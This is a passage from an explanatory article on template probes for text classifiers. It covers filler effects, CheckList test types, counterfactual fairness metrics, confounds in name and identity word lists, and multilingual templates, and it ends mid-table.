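# Probing text classifiers by varying words in template sentences: methods and limits

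## What a template probe is and what it can show

A template probe tests a text classifier, a program that sorts writing into categories. The tester writes a sentence with a gap, fills the gap with different words while keeping the rest of the sentence the same, and records how the classifier's output changes. Researchers have mostly used the method to look for social bias, for instance in toxicity filters of the kind that once scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It works just as well for any other question about which words change a classifier's output.

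### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. In spam detection, the classes are spam and not-spam. In sentiment analysis, where the text might be a film review, they are usually positive and negative. Most classifiers learn from a training set, a collection of texts already labeled with the correct class.

A text classifier usually computes a number, called a score, and uses it to choose a class. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through one of the simplest cases. The classifier in its example turns a review into a handful of features, such as the counts of positive and negative words and whether "no" appears. It multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A sample review with three positive words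 and two negative ones scores 0.70 for the positive class. A large neural network takes many more steps to produce the same kind of score.

A text is labeled as belonging to a class if its score is at or above a threshold. The textbook default is 0.5, but in practice the classifier's users often choose the threshold. For example, OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content. Customers can use the flag or apply their own threshold to the score.

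A classifier's score between 0 and 1 is not always a probability. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was for years the standard tool in research on online abuse. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike real comment sections. A score of 0.7 therefore did not mean that seven in ten such comments were toxic. This matters less for a template probe than for most uses of a classifier, because the probe compares two scores from the same classifier. But a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same thing for two different classifiers.

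### Template, slot and filler

Take the sentence "The [NATIONALITY] restaurant opened on Monday." The fixed sentence with its gap is the template, the gap is the slot, and whatever word or phrase goes into the slot is a filler. Suppose an invented sentiment classifier gives the sentence a positive score of 0.74 when the filler is "Italian" and 0.58 when it is "Mexican". The difference of 0.16 is the filler effect, the change in score when one filler replaces another in the same template. If f(t, a) stands for the score of template t with filler a, the effect of replacing b with a is

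f(t, a) − f(t, b).

That expression must include two fillers because "Mexican" has a filler effect only relative to "Italian" or some other word.

Whether the label also changes depends on the threshold. Both restaurant sentences count as positive at a threshold of 0.5, but only the Italian one does at 0.6. A tester who records only labels can miss a large difference between scores on the same side of the threshold, or overstate a tiny difference between scores on opposite sides.

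A template can have several slots. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) generated thousands of sentences from eleven templates, all with a slot for a person and some with a second slot for an emotion word. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software. A tester can write "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" and CheckList produces every combination of fillers. Ten fillers for each of those three slots would make a thousand sentences.

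Real classifiers produce gaps like the invented one. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) put four celebrities' names into the slot of "I hate [NAME]" and scored the sentences with two models of the time, one for toxicity and one for sentiment.

| Name in the slot | Sentiment (−1 to +1) | Toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
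| Rihanna | −0.60 | 0.69 |
| Taylor Swift | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| Katy Perry | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Justin Timberlake | −0.30 | 0.90 |

Replacing "Rihanna" with "Justin Timberlake" raises the toxicity score by 0.21. With a threshold of 0.75, a site would flag the sentences about Timberlake and Perry but not the other two. The sentiment model gives its most negative score to the Rihanna sentence, which the toxicity model scores as the least toxic of the four. So a filler effect measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another, even when the two models do similar jobs.

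### Why a swap is an experiment

Comparing existing texts is a poor way to learn what causes a classifier's output. Suppose reviews that mention Mexican restaurants get lower scores on average than reviews that mention Italian ones. The reviews might also differ in length, in the prices they complain about, or in how much the writers enjoyed the meal, and any of these could explain the lower scores. An experimenter avoids this problem by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, but usually still can't observe both outcomes for the same subject. A patient in a drug trial, for example, either takes the drug or doesn't, so the trial has to compare averages across groups.

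With a classifier, the obstacle goes away. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that the causal system under study is now the predictor itself, so it may be possible to compute the outcome that would otherwise stay hidden. The tester scores the sentence with "Italian" in it, then again with "Mexican". Only that word has changed, so no other word can account for a difference between the scores. *MindCraft* (2025), a paper on how concepts take shape inside deep models, describes the same kind of substitution as a causal intervention. It replaces "great" with "terrible" in "The movie was great", holds the other words constant, and takes the difference in output as the effect of the intervention.

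If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, two queries are enough to show, without statistics, whether a single swap changes the score. A language model used as a classifier may answer differently on a second run if it picks its words partly at random, so the tester then has to repeat each query and compare averages.

The restaurant example shows only that replacing "Mexican" with "Italian" raises the score by 0.16 in this template and this version of the classifier. This is an individual causal effect, which *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes from an average effect over many texts.

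A probe's results may not hold for later versions of the classifier. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. OpenAI tells its customers to expect continuous upgrades to the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to repeat a probe of it.

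### What a single swap leaves open

The result of one swap may not generalize, since a filler's effect can depend on the template around it. If the same two fillers were used in "I got sick at the [NATIONALITY] restaurant", the gap between their scores might grow, vanish or reverse. A small effect can also mislead, particularly if the developer trained the classifier on similar sentences. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes synthetic training data built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", with demographic groups in the slot for the hateful examples and objects such as "black blanket" for the safe ones. A tester who happened to reuse one of those templates could get a reassuring result that does not hold for other sentences.

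Swapping a word also doesn't show why the score changed. Durrett's university lecture *Interpretability* gives a toy classifier that adds up word weights: −1 for "the", −1 for "movie", +3 for "good" and 0 for "bad". "The movie was good" gets +1, and "the movie was bad" gets −2. The negative score comes entirely from "the" and "movie", since "bad" has no weight. But someone who replaced "good" with "bad" and saw the score drop by 3 points would naturally, and wrongly, conclude that the classifier has learned that "bad" is a negative word.

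When the fillers stand for groups of people, the tester can safely report the effect of changing a name or word, but not the effect of race or gender itself. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes serious doubts about whether an experimenter can intervene on race at all, and mentions a proposal to study observable stand-ins, such as names, instead.

A filler effect might not be a fault. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the pair "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". A sentiment classifier that gave both sentences the same score would be wrong, because their sentiment depends on the name. To call an effect a bias, the tester needs a separate argument that the swap should not have changed the score.

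Harm to users is even harder to infer from a probe, because it depends on whether people write sentences like the template, where the site has set its threshold, and what the site does with flagged text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists responses besides deletion, including temporary holds, age barriers and leaving a post out of recommendations. Some sites send borderline cases to a human moderator. A shift of 0.16 could therefore get someone's post removed on one site and have no effect on another.

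### What the method needs

A template probe requires only the ability to submit text to a classifier and see the output. The classifier can be a fine-tuned model, which is a general language model trained further on labelled examples, or a commercial service whose owner reveals nothing about how it works. The CheckList paper tested both kinds in the same way, using three paid sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and fine-tuned versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The *Lost in Moderation* audit covered five commercial moderation services and had access only to their inputs and outputs. One of its experiments swapped identity words while keeping the rest of each sentence the same.

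The classifier can also be a chatbot-style language model that is asked for a label. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) did this with an instruction to answer only Positive, Negative or Neutral. In this setup, the tester must also keep the wording of the instruction fixed. If the model returns only a label, there are no scores to compare, so the tester can see an effect only when the label changes.

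### How it differs from LIME

LIME, another popular method, also alters the text and uses only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single prediction. LIME makes many copies of an existing text, each with a random set of words missing, and scores each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more influence to copies closer to the original, and the weights indicate which words mattered. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) explains that in practice a placeholder for an unknown word can fill each gap. LIME covers every word of a real text at once, but many of the copies are not sentences anyone would write, and the weighted sum may fit the classifier badly. The explanation can also change from one run to the next, a known weakness that *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026)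 mentions. For a single swap, a template probe compares two complete sentences without fitting a model, but it covers only the slot.

### How it differs from probing classifiers

Template probes have little in common with "probing classifiers" except the name. A probing classifier is trained on another model's activations, the numbers that model computes between input and output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of training a classifier on a sentiment model's activations to predict each word's part of speech. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about parts of speech, but this correlation doesn't show whether the sentiment model uses that information to make its predictions. The method also requires access to the activations, which commercial services don't give. A template probe requires no training and does establish causation, but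 only between the input words and the output score.

### The decisions a tester has to make

Planning a template probe involves several steps, preferably in this order. The tester first chooses the question and the classifier, and records the classifier's version and the date. Next, they write the templates and state, before seeing any scores, what a well-behaved classifier should do with each one. They then choose fillers that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. After that, they decide whether to compare scores or labels, on what scale and at what threshold, and, where the sentences have correct labels, which kinds of error to count. Because one template is rarely enough, they also decide how many rewordings to try, how to combine the results, and which templates to keep aside for checking the conclusion. Finally, they choose some natural text, written by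 people who had no test in mind, and check whether the same effect appears there.

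## Writing the templates and stating the expected result

The tester states the expected result before seeing the scores, because afterwards they could explain almost any gap. For example, they could interpret the 0.16 difference between the two restaurant sentences as evidence of bias, or as a sign that one cuisine gets better reviews.

The expected result also depends on how the tester defines the class. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four current language models on HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences for hate speech detectors. Each model averaged at least 95% accuracy across hateful and non-hateful sentences. But all four gave a different label from HateCheck's on 26 sentences, 24 of which were abuse aimed at individuals or at targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts a sentence as hateful only if it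 attacks a protected group, so it labels these 24 non-hateful. The models classified them by a broader definition, which isn't obviously a mistake.

### The three test types in CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList around three types of test, which differ in what the tester expects.

In a minimum functionality test, every sentence has a known correct label. The template "I [NEGATION] [POSITIVE VERB] the [THING]" produces sentences like "I didn't love the flight", which are negative whichever words fill the slots. This template tests whether the classifier can handle negation and doesn't involve social groups. Google's sentiment service failed on 76% of the sentences.

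In an invariance test, the output should stay the same. A tweet asking an airline to "be the first to fly to [PLACE]" should get the same sentiment whether the place is "Cuba" or "Canada". Scores nearly always change slightly, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the probability changed by more than 0.1.

In a directional expectation test, the score should move in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The template can be a whole tweet to an airline with a slot at the end for a phrase such as "You are lame." Adding the phrase should not make the sentiment score more positive, again with a tolerance of 0.1.

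Invariance and directional tests don't require a correct label for either text, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabeled airline tweets. The tests check only how the two outputs relate, an idea that *Test It Before You Trust It* traces to metamorphic testing, a software-engineering method.

These are some of the failure rates they found, in percent (the figures for the commercial services date from November 2019):

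| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: swap place names | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Direction: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Label: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Label: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Label: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

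An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this. BERT and RoBERTa correctly labeled 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences containing a negation in the film-review data normally used to evaluate them.

Some failures had more to do with the test than with how well the classifier processed language. BERT and RoBERTa failed on 95% and 82% of plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability between one third and two thirds as neutral, but the models had not been trained to produce such probabilities because their training data had only positive and negative labels. A tester should check that the classifier can give the expected answer.

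Later language models do better, though unevenly. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o failed on about 2% of sentences from hand-written sentiment templates, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B failed on about 19%. Negation still caused errors in hate speech detection. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 mislabeled 37% of HateCheck's non-hateful negated statements, and Flan-T5 mislabeled 22%.

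### When "no change" is the wrong expectation

Most bias probes are invariance tests. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, gave the expectation a formal definition, which they call counterfactual token fairness. Let f(x) be the score of a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of texts made by replacing the identity term in x with other identity terms. The classifier meets the standard if

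|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. To measure how far a classifier falls short on one text, they take the average difference:

gap(x) = (1 / |Φ(x)|) · Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|, summed over every x′ in Φ(x).

Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" with "straight" gave 0.02, with "Christian" 0.04, with "Jewish" 0.28 and with "Muslim" 0.46. The differences from the original score are 0.96, 0.94, 0.70 and 0.52, and the gap is their average, 0.78. Because the formula uses absolute values, the gap doesn't show which sentence scored higher.

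Equal scores make sense for "Some people are [GROUP]" but not for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", since people use only "That's so gay" as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Treating them as equal can do harm. When the team trained a version of their classifier with a heavy penalty for scoring swapped texts differently, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One author judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual. The new version also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

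One rule of thumb is to focus on comments that human raters have labeled non-toxic. A harmless comment usually stays harmless after a swap, whereas a toxic one may be toxic only because of the group it mentions. But a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when "white" replaces "black".

Someone writing templates from scratch can avoid most of the problem by putting all the evidence for the label into the fixed words, but the definition must still cover every filler. HateCheck's definition of a protected group lists sex and national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, although immigrants are one of the seven groups in its templates. When Wang and Song added that definition to the instructions, one model, Hy4 Preview, stopped flagging 13 hateful sentences about immigrants, and its output cited the missing category as the reason. Those answers are errors according to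 HateCheck's labels but defensible under the definition as written.

The same experiment shows that a well-founded invariance test can find inconsistent labels. Without the added definition, changing only the group changed the label in 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Hy4 Preview labeled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but not the same sentence about women. Sex is on the list, so this difference is a failure by HateCheck's own standard.

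### Writing by hand or with a language model

Writing templates by hand gives the tester the most control, but it is slow. Xing and colleagues put the rate at five to seven templates an hour, and the time for a full set at half a day to two days. Some testers save time by replacing words in real comments or Wikipedia sentences with slots.

A list of things to test helps people find many more faults. In a user study of CheckList, 18 people with experience in language technology had two hours to look for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people working without help discovered 2.2 significant bugs each on average, while people with a list of language skills to test discovered 5.5. People who also had template tools discovered 6.2, so the list seems to account for most of the improvement, but the tools raised the average number of sentences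 per test from 5 to 198.

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, used a language model to find out which templates would be worth writing. For sentiment, the procedure went like this:

1. They took five words from each of 100,000 film-review sentences and had the language model LLaMA 2 7B continue them into new sentences.
2. They ran each new sentence through the classifier under test and through LLaMA 2, which had four labeled examples to work from. They kept the 10,000 sentences on which the two models' probabilities differed most.
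3. People read through these sentences, looked for recurring phrases and formed guesses about why the classifier was failing.
4. They turned each guess into a template with a fixed correct label, filled its slots to make hundreds of sentences, and measured the classifier's accuracy.

The result was 12 patterns for sentiment and 8 for toxicity. A large RoBERTa classifier that scored 92.4% on a standard film-review test scored 10.2% on sentences of the form "I thought this [NOUN] was [NEGATIVE ADJECTIVE]. I was wrong," which should be labeled positive. A smaller model, DistilBERT, misclassified every sentence of the form "I was blown away by this [NOUN]". The better of the two toxicity classifiers labeled 91% of sentences like "This book is awful" as toxic.

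These accuracies are a poor guide to performance on ordinary text, because the templates came from sentences that the classifier was probably already getting wrong. The method can also miss faults, since the human readers never see sentences that LLaMA 2 mislabels in the same way as the classifier. Some of the expected labels are debatable too. A person who says "I don't think this book is awful" may feel lukewarm about it, and CheckList would accept either positive or neutral. Zhao and colleagues had only two labels available and counted only positive as correct, and the RoBERTa classifier scored 70.5%.

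Xing and colleagues automated the whole process. In AutoTestForge, a language model writes the templates, the lists of fillers and the correct labels, and five classifiers vote on each finished sentence. The program throws out any sentence that all five get right, which raises the failure rates it reports. Two of the four sentiment classifiers under test were also among the five voters.

The failure rate across the four classifiers depended heavily on which language model wrote the templates. When the templates were filled in without further changes, the rate was 12% for Claude 3 Opus, 15% for GPT-4 and 28% for Llama 3 70B, compared with 16% for hand-written templates. AutoTestForge then adds variety by replacing words with related ones, which can make the expected result wrong. In the paper's example, "delicious food" becomes "acceptable food", which is weaker praise.

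Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *SEAHateCheck*. They adapted 655 HateCheck templates to each of four Southeast Asian languages, with native speakers correcting or replacing machine translations. They also had a language model write complete test sentences, using sentences from the templates as examples. The machine-written sentences were about 50% longer and more colloquial, but native speakers judged that only 47% (in Indonesian) to 70% (in Thai) tested what they were supposed to. Much of the saving came from checking fewer sentences, since the native speakers reviewed 400 machine-written sentences and 16,415 from templates.

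### Faults to check for

Even a carefully written template can produce bad sentences. In SEAHateCheck, native speakers marked about 5% of the template sentences they reviewed as nonsensical.

Errors in grammatical agreement are the easiest faults to spot. A slot before "is" can't take both "my neighbor" and "my neighbors". Articles cause a similar problem, because "Italian" needs "an" and "Mexican" needs "a". CheckList can choose the article automatically, but then two words change instead of one, so it is simpler to write "the". Published tests also contain grammatical errors, such as "It isn't a lousy customer service" in CheckList's negation sentences. A classifier that mislabels this sentence may be reacting partly to the bad English.

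Pronouns also have to fit their place in the sentence. "He" works before "feels angry", but "the conversation with" needs "him". "Her" is especially hard to swap automatically because it can correspond to "him" or "his". Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, generated pairs like "man" and "woman" by looking for words that appear in similar contexts. Some pairs were sensible, such as "boy" and "girl", but another was "him" and "girl", which would turn "I met him" into "I met girl". The pair "guy" and "wife" changes marital status as well as gender.

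Other fillers are grammatical but make the sentence odd. A word can have several meanings, so a program that replaces "straight" with "gay" will turn "a straight answer" into nonsense. Templates with several slots are particularly risky, because fillers that work separately may not work together. One of AutoTestForge's sample templates lists "welcome" among its verbs and "seat" among its nouns, so it can produce "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I welcome the seat."

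The effect of a filler is harder to notice when the other words in a template already determine the label. If a sentence calls someone disgusting, its toxicity score may be close to 1 whoever the person is, so changing the filler has little effect. This may be why Garg and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.180 on non-toxic template sentences but only 0.061 on toxic ones. A small gap on such a template is weak evidence that the classifier treats the fillers alike. Filler effects are easier to detect in templates with mild wording or no opinion.

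The practical check is to read the finished sentences as well as the templates. For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 sentences per language with native speakers, corrected the templates and the rules for filling them, and then repeated the process.

### What inflected languages add

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues adapted the English templates from the 2018 audit of two hundred sentiment systems to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. In German, the slot in "The conversation with [PERSON] was irritating" needs a dative form, such as "ihm" for "him" or "ihr" for "her". In Spanish, some emotions go only with the verb "to be" and others only with "to have", so a single template can't take every emotion word. Japanese needed separate active and passive forms. Chinese has no inflection, but its reflexive pronouns work differently, so "found herself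 in" a situation became "was in". The team spent about a week developing the process, and each translation then took about four hours.

A template for an inflected language often has to specify how its words depend on one another. Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, created a notation for this. In French, "Julien est grand" becomes "Juliette est grande", so their template is

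{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}

which gives the adjective the same gender as the name. Italian also needs a rule for the opening letters of a noun, because "the" takes three forms in "il treno", "l'hotel" and "lo studente". Software can generate inflected forms, but its accuracy ranges from over 90% in many languages to 23% in Arabic. Hlavnova and Ruder listed the forms for their own tests by hand.

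Agreement also makes the result harder to interpret. Replacing "Julien" with "Juliette" also changes the adjective to "grande", so a different score might come from the adjective and not from the name. Sometimes the tester can avoid this by making the adjective describe something other than the person. In the Spanish "La conversación con [él/ella] fue irritante", the adjective describes the conversation, so only the pronoun changes.

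### A worked specification

A tester could write up the restaurant probe as follows before running it.

**Hypothesis:** the classifier gives a restaurant sentence a lower positive score with "Mexican" in the slot than with "Italian".

For each template, a well-behaved classifier's two scores should differ by no more than 0.1, because neither nationality is evidence of what the writer thought of the restaurant. Three templates also have a second expected result, which applies to both fillers.

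| Template | Second expectation | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| The [NATIONALITY] restaurant opened on Monday. | None | It expresses no opinion, so other words are unlikely to drown out the filler. |
| We walked past the [NATIONALITY] restaurant on the way home. | None | It is also neutral, but the slot comes later, in case position matters. |
| The food at the [NATIONALITY] restaurant was good. | The label is positive. | The praise is mild enough to leave the score room to rise or fall. |
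| The food at the [NATIONALITY] restaurant was bad. | The score is lower than with "good". | Only the adjective has changed, so this checks that the classifier responds to opinions. |
| The food at the [NATIONALITY] restaurant was not bad. | The score is higher than with "bad". | It tests negation without requiring a choice between positive and neutral. |
| The [NATIONALITY] restaurant was friendly but noisy. | None | The mixed opinion may put the score near the threshold, where a small filler effect can change the label. |

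If the classifier fails a second expectation with both fillers, it has a problem with sentiment in general, and the tester should be cautious about interpreting the nationality gap. All six templates use "the", which avoids the choice between "a" and "an". The tester rejected "The pasta at the [NATIONALITY] restaurant was authentic" because it makes sense with "Italian" but sounds strange with "Mexican".

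## Choosing the words that go into the slots

Two words chosen for the same slot usually differ in more than one way. "Italian" and "Mexican" name different cuisines, but one may also have been more common in the classifier's training data, or have appeared there mostly in reviews of expensive restaurants. If swapping the words changes the score, the tester knows that the word caused the change, but not which of its properties did. Researchers call a property that varies along with the one under study a confound.

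### What else can differ between two words

Word frequency is a confound because a model has had less chance to learn about a rare word, so it may be responding to the rarity and not to the meaning. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, tested the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 on nearly 600 words and phrases that describe people. It seldom gave confused replies to terms that were common in its training data. The exceptions included "pan", "ace" and "poly", which are terms for sexuality but also have unrelated senses. Other senses are a second confound, and they also make frequency counts misleading, since a count for "pan" includes mentions of frying pans.

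Fillers can also differ in register, meaning how formal, polite or dated they are. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*. They used guidelines from three US organizations to sort 56 phrases for people with disabilities into recommended phrases, such as "a blind person", and non-recommended ones, such as "a sight-deficient person". They then took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each phrase, and scored the results for toxicity with Perspective API. Recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 on average and non-recommended phrases by 0.057, about eight times as much. Part of that difference is reasonable, since the second list includes insults such as "an insane person". But a tester who used only one list would get a very different idea of how the classifier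 responds to disability. Despite the low average for recommended phrases, those for a few types of disability still raised the score noticeably.

First names have further confounds, including social class. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) used New York birth records to find names that differ in class but not in race. About 92% of the children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris' mothers. A tester who compared "DaQuan" with a typical middle-class White name would change both race and class.

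People infer social class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names. Even when told the person's education, respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same degree, although the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university. Language models learn from what people write, so they may well make similar associations.

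Names also suggest a person's age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested which of two names five small language models favoured in sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". Some pairs contrasted a name popular in the 1980s with a name of the same gender popular in the 2010s. Four of the five models favoured the 1980s name, and overall age mattered more than race but less than gender. Some of this preference was sensible, since several sentences described middle-aged people. Still, a tester who takes White names from one generation and Black names from another could mistake an effect of age for an effect of race.

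### Frequency and tokens in first names

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, while rarer ones are split into pieces. The split depends on the model. For example, "Nancy" is a single token for BERT but becomes "N" and "ancy" for RoBERTa.

Token counts are a problem for name probes because they differ between groups. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found that White names and male names were especially likely to be single tokens in BERT. To separate the effects of race, gender and token count, they chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of the three. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and added particular words to the wrong answers. For each name and word, they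 counted how often the model chose a wrong answer containing the word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

Each name therefore had a long list of error rates, one for each word. If the model treated two groups of names alike, a program that predicted a name's group from its error rates would be right about half the time. For BERT, the predictions were nearly always right, both when the groups differed in race but had the same gender and token count and when they differed only in token count. So race and token count each affect the error rates, even when the other is controlled for. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

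High accuracy at guessing the group shows that the model treats the names differently, but not that the difference is large or harmful. The groups were also not defined by frequency, and single-token names tend to be common, so part of the apparent token effect could come from frequency.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) later studied that problem with newer models. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, they checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida voter records against 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2% of White names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of Black names. After adjusting for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still only 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White names.

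Nayeem and Rafiei then made 200 pairs of names that were similar in race, gender, frequency and length but differed in token count, such as "Emily" and "Emilee". They put the names into scenarios such as a job application and read the probabilities of various adjectives from the middle layers of three language models. On average, single-token names shifted about 2 to 3 percentage points of probability toward adjectives that fitted the scenario, such as "excellent" for a fellowship and "worried" for a medical assessment. The effect was clear in Qwen3-4B, small in Llama 3.1 8B and mixed in Ministral 3 3B.

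That doesn't tell a tester which way to correct a score, because by the models' final layers the effect had shrunk for fellowships and reversed for hiring and medical assessments. Nayeem and Rafiei also don't claim to have isolated tokenization as the cause. They matched names by how many Florida voters have them, but nobody outside the developers knows how often each name appeared in the training text.

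Bhetwal and colleagues found no large effect of token count, but they took their names from the 500 most popular for each decade and gender, which probably left little variation in length. The models they tested also chose between two names in one prompt, and the order of the names affected the choice more than anything else about them. The odds of picking the name listed first were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of picking the second.

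Testers can run every name through the classifier's tokenizer and compare names with the same token count. They cannot do this for a commercial service that doesn't disclose its tokenizer.

### Names or explicit group terms

A tester can mention a group directly, as in "a Black man", or use a name that suggests it. A direct term leaves no doubt about which group is meant, and it also works for groups that names can't suggest, such as disabled or gay people. However, it can make the group the topic of a sentence that would otherwise be about something else.

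A name fits into almost any sentence about a person, but it is an uncertain signal of race. In the New York records that Gaddis used, 80% of children named Jamal had Black mothers, but only 56% of those named Keisha did. Distinctive names also leave out most Black children, only 18.9% of whom had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. In a survey of 7,881 people, respondents were less likely to identify a name as Black if it was popular with educated Black mothers, such as "Jalen" or "Nia", than if it was popular with less educated Black mothers, such as "DaShawn" or "Tanisha". So the names that signal race most clearly also tend to signal class. Names can signal many other traits, too. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, which a tester can use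 to match names more closely.

The choice between direct identity terms and names depends on what the classifier is for. People often mention their own identity in online comments, so direct terms suit a toxicity filter. Job applications contain names but rarely state the applicant's race, so names suit a résumé screener. Using both is a useful check because they have different confounds, so an effect that appears with both is harder to attribute to token counts or an odd-sounding description.

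### Where word lists come from

Many testers take their fillers from an earlier paper. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on measuring bias and found that seven of the papers had reused lists from previous bias research. Some lists contained the association they were supposed to measure. One list of words for domestic work included "mom", which would make domestic work look female in any text. A list of surnames for Black Americans and a list for White Americans both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

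The choice of word list can change the conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno compared six published lists of words for women. One consisted of words like "she" and "her", another included "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and a third included "nanny" and "socialite". They used each list to test whether women are associated more strongly with unpleasant words in reviews of romance novels or in reviews of history books and biographies. Some lists showed a large difference between the two kinds of review, while others showed no significant one.

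These tests used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The problem may be larger or smaller for classifiers, but a template probe depends on its word list in the same way, and the same advice applies. That advice is to find out where a list came from, check the frequency and part of speech of its words, repeat the measurement with a different list, and publish every word used.

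Smith and colleagues tried to make a list that leaves fewer people out. Their dataset, HolisticBias, has 594 descriptors on 13 axes, including ability, age, body type, religion and socioeconomic class. They began with their own suggestions, then looked for related words in a dictionary database and in word embeddings. More than two dozen people, including specialists and members of the groups concerned, reviewed the list and added to it. Combining the descriptors with 26 templates and nouns such as "grandmother" produced 459,758 sentences.

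The longer list revealed effects that a probe of race and gender alone would miss. A classifier for offensive dialogue rated sentences of the form "I'm [DESCRIPTION]" and "I love [DESCRIPTION]" as very likely offensive when the descriptor was an insult such as "hideous", but also when it was "gay" or "with a limb difference". The list is still limited to American English, has only a few nationalities and the most basic terms for race, and doesn't combine descriptors, as in "homeless and disabled". A long list also doesn't remove confounds, since its words differ in frequency, register and number of senses.

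### Sentences that name White people

Even a direct and polite group term can produce a strange result. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, ran sentiment probes with terms for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. They used three sets of templates:

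| Template set | Example | Correct labels | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
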